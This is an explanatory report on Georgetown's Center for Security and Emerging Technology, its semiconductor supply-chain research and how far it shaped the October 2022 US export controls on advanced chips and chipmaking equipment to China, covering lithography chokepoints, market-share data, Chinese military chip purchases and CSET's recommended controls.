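# CSET's semiconductor research and the October 2022 US chip export controls

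## The controls, the research centre and the question of influence

On 7 October 2022 the United States Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced computer chips and the equipment used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said that China uses such chips in weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, in military planning and in human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). *A Seismic Shift*, by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),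 a Washington think tank, called the October announcement the most expansive export control action in decades.

Accounts differ on who was behind the policy, and much of the dispute concerns the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET researchers had argued for controls on chipmaking equipment since 2019, and several of them held White House posts while officials wrote the rule. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement, provided the centre's founding money. In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis argued that people from the movement's longtermist wing were "key players" in a decision that many commentators had attributed to protectionism and hostility to China. Davis went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), writing that the controls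 "gave every indication" of CSET's careful direction.

Other accounts credit CSET with less influence. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET was one of the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through the possible policies. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), which drew on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, found that many of Biden's top technology advisers had developed their thinking at institutes such as CSET. It also found that the controls took more than a year and a half to put in place, while departments disagreed sharply over how far to go.

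### From design to finished chip

A chip, or semiconductor device, is a small piece of silicon that can carry tens of billions of tiny electrical switches called transistors. Logic chips do calculations, DRAM chips hold the data a computer is working on, and NAND flash chips keep data when the power is off. Making chips involves four kinds of work, usually done by different firms in different countries.

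Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, first design the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence lead the EDA market, together with Siemens EDA.

Other firms build the chipmaking equipment, called semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) in the trade. The most demanding machines do lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind. The previous generation, ArF immersion lithography, uses light of a much longer wavelength and so prints coarser patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make many of the other machines.

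In fabrication, a chip factory, or fab, coats a disc of silicon with light-sensitive material, prints a pattern, etches it into the surface, adds new material and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this work for Nvidia, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's leading fabricator. In packaging, the last step, a plant cuts the disc into single chips and mounts each one in a casing with its electrical connections. For AI chips, the plant also places stacks of fast memory close to the processor, because the processor is idle while it waits for data. According to figures in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, this high-bandwidth memory raised the flow of data from 25 gigabytes a second to 3.35 terabytes a second.

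Policy writers use "chokepoint" to mean an input to advanced chips that only a few countries or firms can supply. EUV machines are the clearest example. A government with authority over the supplier can withhold the input, leaving buyers with no other source. If the suppliers are in several countries, the controls have to be plurilateral, meaning that those countries apply them together. Otherwise a Chinese fab that cannot buy an American machine may buy a Japanese one.

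A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean more advanced nodes, so a 7 nm process packs more transistors into the same area than a 14 nm process. The number once corresponded to the size of a part of the transistor, but is now closer to a brand name. Different types of machine can produce the same node. TSMC made its early 7 nm chips without EUV, by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one over another. A country without the best lithography can therefore still reach an advanced node, at greater expense per chip.

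The case for controlling AI by controlling chips rests on how developers train AI systems. Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model as the system works through its data. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which developers can divide among thousands of chips running at once. Total computing power depends on how fast the chips are, how many there are and how quickly they exchange results. Chips from a newer node do more calculations for the same electricity, so a developer needs fewer of them and loses less time passing data between them.

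Developers can still use older chips for AI if they buy more of them and pay for the extra power, space and wiring. Biden officials knew this. According to Chivvis and Hsia, they gave up the old aim of a fixed two-generation lead because large clusters of older chips would soon match the newest ones for training, especially for a country willing to ignore the cost. Chip controls therefore make a rival's AI training slower and more expensive. Much of the later argument over the policy has been about how much slower, which is an empirical question.

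### How American export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, an interview with the bureau's former head, describes it as "a little-known wing of the government" until the China rules. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy sit with Commerce on the committee that approves changes to the bureau's main blacklist. The National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy across departments, brings the agencies together on large questions.

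The basic tool is the licence, a government permission for a particular export. BIS keeps a list of items that need one, and it can also impose the requirement on a single company. In August 2022, for instance, officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS treats applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses them unless there is a special reason to approve. The October 2022 rule set that policy for equipment going to Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, while BIS would judge applications for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case.

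Some controls depend on the buyer or the intended use as well as the product. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and the first Trump administration added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. Under end-use controls, an item that an exporter may freely ship to a Chinese office may need a licence if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. Both kinds of control are weak because they rely on the seller knowing who will really use the goods and for what. Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, explains why the October 2022 controls broke with this approach. China's policy of military-civil fusion commits civilian technology firms to supporting the armed forces, so American officials concluded that they could keep the best AI chips from the Chinese military only by ending sales to everyone in the country.

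The foreign direct product rule lets the United States regulate goods that a foreign company makes abroad if the maker used American technology or equipment. The United States turned to the rule against China because its 2019 listing of Huawei had failed to stop many suppliers from selling to the company. The suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. The Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, which allowed it to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company with factories in Taiwan, from making Huawei's chips. Two weeks after the October 2022 announcement, CSET's newsletter reported that the package contained three new versions of the rule.

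Nearly all of these instruments were in use before 2022. CSIS's analysts judged that the novelty lay in how BIS combined them and aimed them at particular technologies. Because the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule already existed, any contribution by an outside group such as CSET must have been to the choice of targets, the combination of tools or the case for using them.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

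CSET began with a single grant of $55 million over five years, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded to Georgetown University in January 2019. The university announced the centre on 28 February, the same day Open Philanthropy published *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019). According to Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the grant made CSET, part of the School of Foreign Service, the largest American centre on AI and policy. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and almost $39 million that August. By then CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, and it had over 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

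CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. His standing in Washington was a large part of the case for the grant. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy described private reference checks with defence, intelligence and policy leaders, and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

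Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Longtermism, a view common within it, prioritises protecting the long-run future, and many longtermists consider advanced AI one of the main dangers to that future. CSET is connected to the movement through its funding and leadership. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, believed that Matheny broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", and Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy's staff. The EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records that Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, recommended CSET in a report on safeguarding the long-term future. But CSET's researchers did not necessarily all share its donor's beliefs, and the founding team also included a former China analyst from the Central Intelligence Agency,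 a former Pentagon official and a former chief judge of the military appeals court.

Open Philanthropy's stated case for funding CSET mentions computing but neither chips nor export controls. The funder wanted policymakers to have better advice about AI. It also thought national security officials were too preoccupied with technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. That concern fits poorly with a policy of seeking the largest possible lead. This is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy funded CSET to obtain chip controls, but it leaves open what CSET's researchers recommended once they had studied the subject.

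### What would count as influence

Accounts of CSET's role tend to conflate four claims about what the centre supplied: the idea of the controls, the technical analysis behind them, the people who wrote them, and the decisive push that turned a proposal into a rule. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Evidence of CSET's influence on the controls is limited. Officials developed the controls in relative secrecy to hide their scale from China. BIS put the equipment restrictions into force on the day it announced them and took public comments afterwards, so there are no earlier comments to show who had asked for what. Much therefore depends on interviews, and Chivvis and Hsia warn of "perhaps self-aggrandizements" among the people they spoke to. Critics and supporters of effective altruism both have a better story if CSET steered the White House,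 so any agreement between them about its influence is weak evidence. Among supporters, Rob Wiblin, a host at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, introduced CSET in 2025 as possibly the most influential think tank in its field.

A CSET proposal that came before any similar official action would support the claim that the idea was CSET's. But before the Biden administration took office, the Trump administration had already put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's most advanced machines. The broad idea of using chips as leverage against China was therefore not CSET's alone, and a claim to originality has to concern something narrower, such as controls on equipment for a whole class of Chinese fabs. Not every similar proposal is independent evidence. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress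 set up, recommended chip-related export controls in its 2021 final report, but Matheny was both one of its commissioners and CSET's director.

Two groups working separately could both find that China depended on foreign lithography, because the fact was public. General agreement between CSET's technical analysis and the rule would therefore be weak evidence of influence. The two groups would be much less likely to pick the same unusual threshold or make the same mistake, so a match of that kind would be strong evidence. The government's own analysis complicates the question. Tarun Chhabra, who had come to the NSC from CSET, and Chris McGuire, who had come from the NSCAI, led White House assessments to find the chokepoints and the legal means of using them. CSET's published work may have been the basis of those assessments or only one of several sources.

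The claim that CSET influenced the controls through its people is the easiest to document and probably the easiest to overrate. From the start, CSET aimed to prepare staff for "key roles within the policy community", and its researchers did obtain such roles. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes a description of Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow who joined the White House, as "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, and several former officials described Chhabra similarly to The Wire China. But an administration that already wanted export controls would naturally hire people who had argued for them, so the appointments may be as much a consequence of the policy as a cause of it. Separating the two requires knowing what Biden's advisers intended before they hired anyone from CSET, and what these officials did in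 office that another competent appointee would not have done.

The largest claim is that CSET gave a decisive push. For this to be true, the decision must have been one that could have gone either way, and a CSET paper, or a person from CSET, must have settled it. If the military, Congress and the president were all moving towards controls anyway, CSET's absence might have changed only the date and the design. Both were important in this case. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100 in 2022, and officials wanted the rule in place before Chinese companies could buy it; a year's delay would have let those companies buy the chips. The exact performance limit also decided which products Nvidia could go on selling. CSET could therefore have mattered a great deal even if the United States would have acted without it.

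## What CSET found about the chip supply chain

In January 2021, the month President Biden took office, CSET published *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a long inventory of who makes what in the chip industry. It identified the parts of the industry that might serve as targets for controls or would limit a government's options. Saif Khan, the lead author, made policy recommendations based on the findings in a companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021).

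For several dozen types of chipmaking machine, Khan and colleagues gave the size of the market, the leading firms and the best that Chinese firms could make. This inventory is relevant to CSET's influence because officials drafting equipment controls need to know which machines China cannot make for itself.

### Building the map

CSET divided chip production into design, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. These stages rely on chipmaking equipment, materials, electronic design automation (EDA) software and "core IP", reusable blocks of circuit design that one firm licenses to others. Most smartphone processors, for instance, use designs from the British firm Arm.

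This scheme was not unusual. Khan and colleagues cited a 2016 publication by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, for the outline. *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (2021), published by the European think tank interface five months after CSET's paper, has almost the same headings. An official could therefore have used these categories without reading CSET's paper, though the detail within them is more distinctive.

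Most of the numbers came from commercially available sources, and most are for 2019. The market research firm VLSI Research supplied the equipment sales, and the trade association SEMI supplied the capacity of the world's fabs. The authors relied largely on company product pages, trade news and Chinese state media for the abilities of individual Chinese firms, and they often hedged with "purportedly". In 2018, state media reported that a Chinese laboratory had reached a resolution of 22 nm with a 365 nm light source. Khan and colleagues judged the report probably not credible because it did not fit what engineers knew of machines of that type.

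CSET assigned each firm's market share to the country where the firm has its headquarters. A chip that Intel makes in Ireland therefore counts as American. Mentor Graphics, an EDA firm that belongs to Germany's Siemens, evidently counts as American too, since Europe's share of EDA is zero. Headquarters are a reasonable first guide for export controls, because a government can most easily give orders to its own companies, but Khan and colleagues acknowledged that they are a poor guide to where the work happens. Chinese firms had 14 per cent of the packaging business, but China was home to 22 per cent of the world's packaging plants, and six of the ten largest packaging operators in China were American. Khan and colleagues called this "arguably a supply chain vulnerability for the United States".

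To compare the segments, CSET also estimated how much value each adds to finished chips. Firms such as Intel design, make and package their own chips and do not report these activities separately, so CSET inferred the split from firms that specialise. Fabless companies, which design chips but own no fabs, sold $106.6 billion of chips in 2019 and paid about $59.5 billion to foundries, the fabs that make chips for other firms. Fabrication therefore took about 56 cents of each dollar of sales. Applying that ratio to the other $337.9 billion of sales gave $188.6 billion, for a world fabrication total of $248.1 billion. Packaging came to $53.4 billion by a similar method, and design was the remaining $143 billion. CSET then subtracted what each step spends on its inputs, such as the $66.4 billion that fabs spent on equipment.

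The split between design and fabrication is rough because it assumes that integrated firms divide their costs the way fabless firms and their suppliers do. Memory makers compete mainly on price and probably spend less of each dollar on design. The figures for equipment and software are more reliable because they come from actual sales.

The table gives the resulting estimates from Khan and colleagues. It leaves out a small "other" category.

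| Segment | Share of chip value | US | Japan | Europe | Taiwan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | 0% | 0% | <1% | <1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 43% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Wafers (blank silicon discs) | 2.5% | 0% | 56% | 14% | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| Equipment for fabs | 14.9% | 44% | 29% | 23% | <1% | 2% | 1% |
| Equipment for packaging and testing | 2.4% | 23% | 44% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 9% |
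| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 10% | 10% | 6% | 19% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 10% | 8% | 19% | 22% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 7% | 5% | 29% | 13% | 14% |
| Whole chain | | 39% | 14% | 11% | 12% | 16% | 6% |

### China's position in each segment

China's 6 per cent share of the supply chain's value came mostly from fabrication, design and packaging. It also did well in packaging tools, but it had almost none of the market for fab equipment, EDA software or core IP. A segment's share of value doesn't reflect its importance. EDA software adds only 1.5 per cent, but nobody can design a leading-edge chip without it.

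China's EDA industry employed about 300 engineers, while Synopsys alone had more than 5,000. China's best EDA firm, Empyrean, could handle the whole design process only for certain simpler chips. The gap was hard to close because Intel, Samsung and TSMC gave the leading American EDA firms early access to the details of each new manufacturing process. Chinese firms received those details later and only in part, so their software lagged behind each new process.

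Chinese firms held 21 per cent of the world's logic foundry capacity, but this figure overstates China's position because much of that capacity was planned or poorly used, and most of it was at old nodes. TSMC, Samsung and Intel owned virtually all the capacity for logic chips at 10 nm or below. SMIC had reached 14 nm, but it could process only 6,000 wafers a month, about 0.2 per cent of the world's logic capacity at 16 nm and below.

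China did better at designing AI chips than its overall share suggests, and its bigger problem was manufacturing them. Its one significant maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use most for training AI, sold $36 million worth in 2019, at the outdated 28 nm node. But chips that do only AI calculations are easier to design than GPUs, and Khan and colleagues rated one of these, Huawei's Ascend 910, competitive with those of the leading firms. Huawei needed Arm's designs to create it and TSMC's 7 nm process to make it.

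From this evidence Khan and colleagues rated US and Chinese abilities in each item as high, moderate, low or minimal. They called an item a chokepoint for China if advanced chips require it, only the United States and its allies make it, and China's ability was low or minimal. The ratings are judgements and do not follow mechanically from market shares. The ratings covered some materials as well as machines. Japanese firms held 90 per cent of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print, and Chinese firms could not make the advanced grades. Memory chip design, however, seemed unlikely to remain a major chokepoint, because memory is easier to produce and competition on price suits Chinese firms.

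### Why lithography is the tightest chokepoint

The lithography machine used for advanced chips is called a scanner. It shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. The photoresist coating dissolves where the light reaches it, leaving the pattern ready for etching. The scanner repeats the exposure across the wafer to print dozens of copies.

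An ArF immersion scanner uses 193 nm light and passes it through a layer of water to sharpen the image, while an EUV scanner uses 13.5 nm light. According to Khan and colleagues, mass production requires EUV scanners at the 5 nm node and either EUV or ArF immersion scanners between 28 nm and 7 nm. Most fabs used immersion scanners even at 45 nm.

The Netherlands had already stopped EUV exports to China, and CSET's researchers believed that this alone kept Chinese fabs from going beyond 7 nm. Immersion scanners were still for sale, so a Chinese fab could in principle reach 7 nm with foreign machines. Without either kind of scanner, it could not mass-produce chips at 28 nm or below. Immersion scanners were therefore the larger source of leverage, even though EUV had received most of the attention.

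Only ASML and Japan's Nikon supplied immersion scanners, and only ASML supplied EUV scanners. China's one contender, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had reportedly developed a 90 nm ArF machine without immersion and planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine in 2021 or 2022. Chinese fabs were not using even the 90 nm machine for mass production. SMEE's customers used its scanners for packaging, which is less demanding.

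Khan and colleagues reviewed other ways of printing fine patterns and found none that could replace scanners in chip production. Electron-beam machines match the resolution of the best scanners, but they draw each pattern line by line, without a mask. They work well for making photomasks, of which a fab needs few, and are far too slow for making chips. Imprint lithography presses a template onto the wafer and could in theory be fast enough, but it caused too many defects.

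Copying an EUV scanner would take a Chinese firm a long time. ASML describes an EUV machine as having 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing, and each sold for about $123 million. The parts have to work together at nanometre precision, thousands of times a day, with very few errors. ASML needed about ten years to get from its first sale of an EUV machine to one that was good enough for mass production. Its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped by buying 23 per cent of the company for about €4 billion and putting another €1.5 billion into its research. Even Nikon and Canon, the next most advanced makers of lithography machines, were not trying to develop EUV.

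A Chinese fab would need more than a working scanner to print at the most advanced nodes without foreign help. Only Japanese firms made the most advanced machines for coating wafers with photoresist and developing it afterwards, and China could not make leading-edge photomasks or the machines that write and inspect them. Each of these is a smaller obstacle than the scanner, but the fab would have to overcome them all.

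### How China might catch up in equipment

The other machines in a fab varied much more. The table lists some of them with their 2019 market shares, taken from the January 2021 paper by Khan and colleagues.

| Type of equipment | Leading suppliers | Chinese share | Chinese ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | 0% | None |
| ArF immersion scanners | ASML, Nikon | 0% | None, 28 nm machine in development |
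| Testers for complex logic chips | Advantest, Teradyne | 0% | None |
| Defect inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | 1.3% | Minimal |
| Atomic layer deposition (adding films one atom thick) | ASM International, Tokyo Electron | 1.0% | Low, mostly at 14 nm and above |
| Etching of insulating layers | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | 2.9% | High, to 5 nm |
| Attaching chips in packaging | Besi, ASM Pacific | 35.3% | High |

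In March 2021, Will Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson asked how this position might change. Their CSET study, *China’s Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, found that China had serious weaknesses in almost every type of equipment. The worst were in lithography and in metrology and inspection, which measure wafers and check them for faults. The study also identified five "accelerants" that could speed China's progress: components, subsidies, knowledge that can be written down, knowledge that cannot, and cooperation between toolmakers and fabs.

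Toolmakers buy components such as light sources, lasers and optics from specialists and assemble them. If a ban covered only finished machines, a Chinese firm could still import the light source for an immersion scanner and save years of work. Hunt and his co-authors therefore wanted controls on both the machines and their components.

CSET's researchers expected money to matter less. Beijing was spending about $15 billion a year on its chip industry as a whole, and they thought the funds available to toolmakers probably exceeded what their young industry could use well.

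Chinese firms could acquire written knowledge by taking foreign machines apart or stealing designs. Tacit know-how, which engineers learn by adjusting machines for years and could not fully put into a manual, is harder to obtain. It spreads mainly when people change jobs. CSET estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked at equipment firms outside China. Few returned, but those who did often took top posts. The pool was small, but its size does not measure how much knowledge each engineer could bring back, and a few of the right people might matter more than hundreds of others.

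The last accelerant, testing in a working fab, is the most awkward for export controls. A new machine needs years of this testing before it is good enough for mass production. Chinese toolmakers, which supplied only about 5 per cent of the equipment China bought in 2017, had trouble finding fabs willing to test their machines, since a fab loses money on every faulty wafer and could buy a proven machine from abroad. The exception was AMEC, whose etching machines were used in TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm production, though not on the finest features. AMEC was also perhaps the most advanced Chinese toolmaker in any category, which fits the study's account of how toolmakers improve, though one company is not enough to prove it.

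If the account is right, a ban on foreign machines has two opposite effects. It deprives Chinese engineers of machines to copy, but it also gives Chinese fabs a reason to use inferior domestic ones and help improve them. Which effect is larger depends on the machine. A Chinese firm was already close to the frontier in etching, so extra customers could help it a great deal, but there was no Chinese EUV machine for a fab to test.

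### What the Chinese military was buying

CSET's supply-chain papers dealt with China's ability to make chips. In June 2022, four months before the export controls, CSET published *Silicon Twist*, which looked at what the Chinese military could buy. *Silicon Twist* reviewed 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for AI chips, covering 97 chips in total.

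American companies (Nvidia, Xilinx, which is now part of AMD, Intel and Microsemi) had designed nearly all of the 97 chips. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them, and seven Chinese intermediaries sold them. CSET concluded that probably none of the chips had needed an export licence from any government. It gave three reasons: none of the seven sellers appeared on an American list of restricted buyers; most of the chips were GPUs, which were not a controlled product; and the American rule on military buyers did not cover chips that a foreign factory had made and shipped from outside the United States.

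The sample is small. Only about one record in 2,750 concerned AI chips, and those contracts covered 97 chips in total, or about four each on average. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China’s Path to AI Superiority* (2022) misreported the 97 chips as "97 public records" of purchases. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so these purchases don't show whether the military was building large systems. CSET called its findings a "limited view" because they rely on what the Chinese military chooses to publish. They leave out secret purchases, which may well be more important.

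CSET had a few clear cases of the Chinese military getting American-designed chips through middlemen, which is enough to show that it could. The claim that the military depended on such chips is harder to support. CSET found no public order for a high-end AI chip of Chinese design, but Khan and colleagues had written the year before that the Chinese military was the main customer for Chinese logic chips, and that China's GPU maker sold largely to military buyers. Both findings can be true, because CSET treated only chips at 12 nm or below as fit for cutting-edge AI, and the Chinese GPUs were at 28 nm. The military may have bought plenty of Chinese chips for work that the study did not count.

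Later research has used larger samples. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies through which the military kept acquiring Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips years after the controls began. This supports *Silicon Twist* on the use of intermediaries. *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (Konaev, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2023) is a weaker check because its Chinese records come from April to November 2020, the same year as those in *Silicon Twist*. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most AI-related contracts in its sample were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence sector, which is a reason not to treat the seven vendors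 as typical suppliers of military AI.

*Silicon Twist* also exposed a limit of the supply-chain map. American firms had designed almost every chip in the sample, but their market share gave Washington no control over these sales. Chips are hard to trace once they reach a distributor, and the military often bought complete AI systems from universities and private companies that had bought the chips legally. CSET concluded that rules aimed at particular buyers were unlikely to be enough.

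### Market share and leverage

In the abstract of the January 2021 paper, Khan promised to show where the United States and its allies "possess the greatest leverage", but most of the paper's numbers are market shares. Market shares record what buyers chose when they were free to choose, while leverage depends on what buyers could do if the seller refused them, how long that would take and how much it would cost. Market shares may therefore overstate leverage, since a Chinese fab that always bought American machines may have done so only because they were better.

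Market share can overstate or understate how strong a chokepoint is. Only American firms made the machines that mark wafers with identifying codes, but the whole market was worth about $500,000 a year and, according to the paper, China could readily develop such machines itself. China had under 3 per cent of the market for machines that etch insulating layers, yet its machines were good enough for TSMC, and the United States had removed dry etching equipment from its control list in 2016 because China was already competitive.

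Khan and colleagues address this problem most fully in an endnote. They wrote that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is physical and hard to steal or copy, if it is expensive, if making it takes know-how that people carry in their heads, and if there are few suppliers, especially where high costs keep others out. Scanners meet all four conditions. EDA software, in which American firms have a 96 per cent market share, does poorly on the first because it can be copied. A Chinese designer who lost access might keep using installed copies. Those copies would become less useful over time because they would lack the details of new manufacturing processes, but a ban would take effect more slowly than the market share implies.

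The endnote goes beyond a list of shares to something closer to a theory of leverage. However, the paper does not score each machine on the four conditions or estimate how many years China would need to replace it. An official choosing between targets would most want to know the replacement time.

The market research firm Yole Group estimates how much of China's own demand Chinese suppliers meet. In 2025 the share was above 30 per cent for deposition, for etching and cleaning, and for the machines that polish wafers flat. It was around 12 per cent for inspection and ion implantation, and below 5 per cent for lithography. In 2017 Chinese firms had supplied only about 5 per cent of their home market. As a rough test, these figures suggest that low shares did not mean China was unable to replace foreign machines in several of these categories, though they did in lithography. Two CSET analysts,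 Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, reached the same view of lithography from the centre's updated data, writing in CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* that it "remains the critical chokepoint".

This test is imperfect because the controls themselves pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers, so the 2025 rates do not show what China would have achieved without them. Yole also found that China still relied heavily on imports for leading-edge manufacturing, which suggests that much of the gain was at older nodes. Even so, the ranking is close to what one would have predicted from the endnote's conditions. It is quite different from a ranking by market share, which would have made scanners and logic-chip testers look equally secure.

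Market shares also leave out what China could withhold. In 2019, China produced 95.7 per cent of the world's primary low-grade gallium and 83.6 per cent of the tungsten, both of which the chip industry uses. Khan and colleagues reported these figures, but the chokepoints they identified are all places where China depends on other countries.

CSET estimated that the United States and its allies accounted for 92 per cent of chip value. Adding the countries together is the largest source of overstatement about American control, because they could use that position only if their governments agreed to. American firms had only 44 per cent of the market for fab equipment and made neither of the advanced kinds of scanner, so the United States could not cut off the supply alone.

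## What CSET told policymakers to do

No country alone could cut China off from the machines for making advanced chips, so CSET's researchers addressed their advice to a small group of governments. In four papers between December 2019 and January 2021, they recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withhold these machines but let China keep importing the chips themselves. The papers differ on how advanced a machine should be before governments withhold it, and the later ones are more specific about which chips China should be able to buy.

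### From a memo to a plan

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called lithography machines the "primary choke-point" in China's supply of AI chips, and machines for depositing material, etching it and checking the results secondary ones. Khan argued that without foreign equipment of these kinds, Chinese fabs would eventually be limited to the 90 nm node at best, while leading AI chips typically came from the 16 nm node or smaller. Khan wrote that coordinated controls "could preserve" the allied lead, but did not recommend them. The memo lists possible drawbacks (lost sales, firms moving abroad, Chinese retaliation), and Khan promised a fuller study.

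The most practical suggestions are in the memo's endnotes. Lithography machines for 45 nm and below were already on American and international control lists, but governments often granted export licences for them. Khan suggested that governments could adopt a presumption of denial and refuse most or all applications, which would mainly change how officials handled licences and require few new listings. If the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could restrict the other machines, which their own firms dominated. Khan set the cutoff at 45 or 65 nm because a Chinese firm was already developing a 90 nm scanner, and because AI chips at 90 nm were too slow to be worth blocking.

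Two months later, in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn, also at CSET, compared chipmaking equipment with other things Washington might restrict. Flynn opposed controls on general-purpose AI software. American companies gave most of it away online, so controls would have hindered American researchers without keeping the software from China. Existing rules already covered software and data for specific military or surveillance uses. Equipment was a much better target because the machines are large and rare, and firms in a few democracies make nearly all of them.

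Flynn also argued that equipment controls had to come first, because broad controls on AI chips would otherwise push China to build its own. Until the equipment controls were in force, Flynn wrote, the United States should restrict chips only for particular users and uses.

By April 2020, CSET's researchers were recommending equipment controls. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published with the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote that the United States and its allies "can and should" impose them. Their highest priority was a presumption of denial for lithography machines capable of 45 nm or below. They also pointed out a loophole in the existing lists, which covered all EUV machines but not the more advanced immersion machines.

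Khan and Flynn based their case on how few advanced fabs the world can support. They counted 26 chipmakers with current or planned capacity at 45 nm or below, but only three at 5 nm. If only a few firms can survive at the frontier, a heavily subsidised Chinese one would probably displace an American, Taiwanese or South Korean one. They calculated that state support equalled over 40 per cent of SMIC's revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3 per cent for Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

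Khan and Flynn also estimated that the controls would cut China's share of the world's fab capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent. Measured in transistors, which gives more weight to advanced fabs, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent. These estimates depend on the assumption that China could neither replace its imported machines nor keep them running in the long term, so Khan and Flynn removed every Chinese-owned fab at 45 nm or below from the total. Their precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that halted production after American controls in 2018 led American and Dutch equipment firms to withdraw their staff. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing the machines in its new $6 billion fab, and a company whose engineers had run a fab for years might do better.

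### The decision tree

The January 2021 brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* gives the fullest version of the plan. In it, Khan grouped the possible controls under three goals, to be tried in order. A flowchart shows which control should follow if another succeeds or fails. The table lists all the options.

| Goal | Option | What governments would restrict | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
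| Slow fab building | 1A | EUV and ArF immersion scanners | Netherlands and Japan; US and Germany for components |
| | 1B | Other key chipmaking machines | US and Japan, plus others for some machines |
| | 1C | Both of these groups of machines | US, Netherlands, Japan and others as needed |
| | 2 | Photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines | US, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and Sweden |
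| | 3 | EDA software that supports Chinese fabs | US |
| Slow chip design | 4A | EDA software for Chinese chip designers | US |
| | 4B | Circuit designs that Chinese designers license | US and UK |
| | 5 | Technical files from the leading fabs that Chinese EDA firms need | US, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Control access to chips | 6A | Chips leaving advanced fabs | US, Taiwan and South Korea |
| | 6B | Chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software | US and Japan, perhaps the Netherlands |
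| | 6C | Chips made abroad from American or British designs | US and UK |
| | 7 | Chip designs sent to China for manufacture there | US and allies |
| | 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing | US and other countries with large cloud providers |

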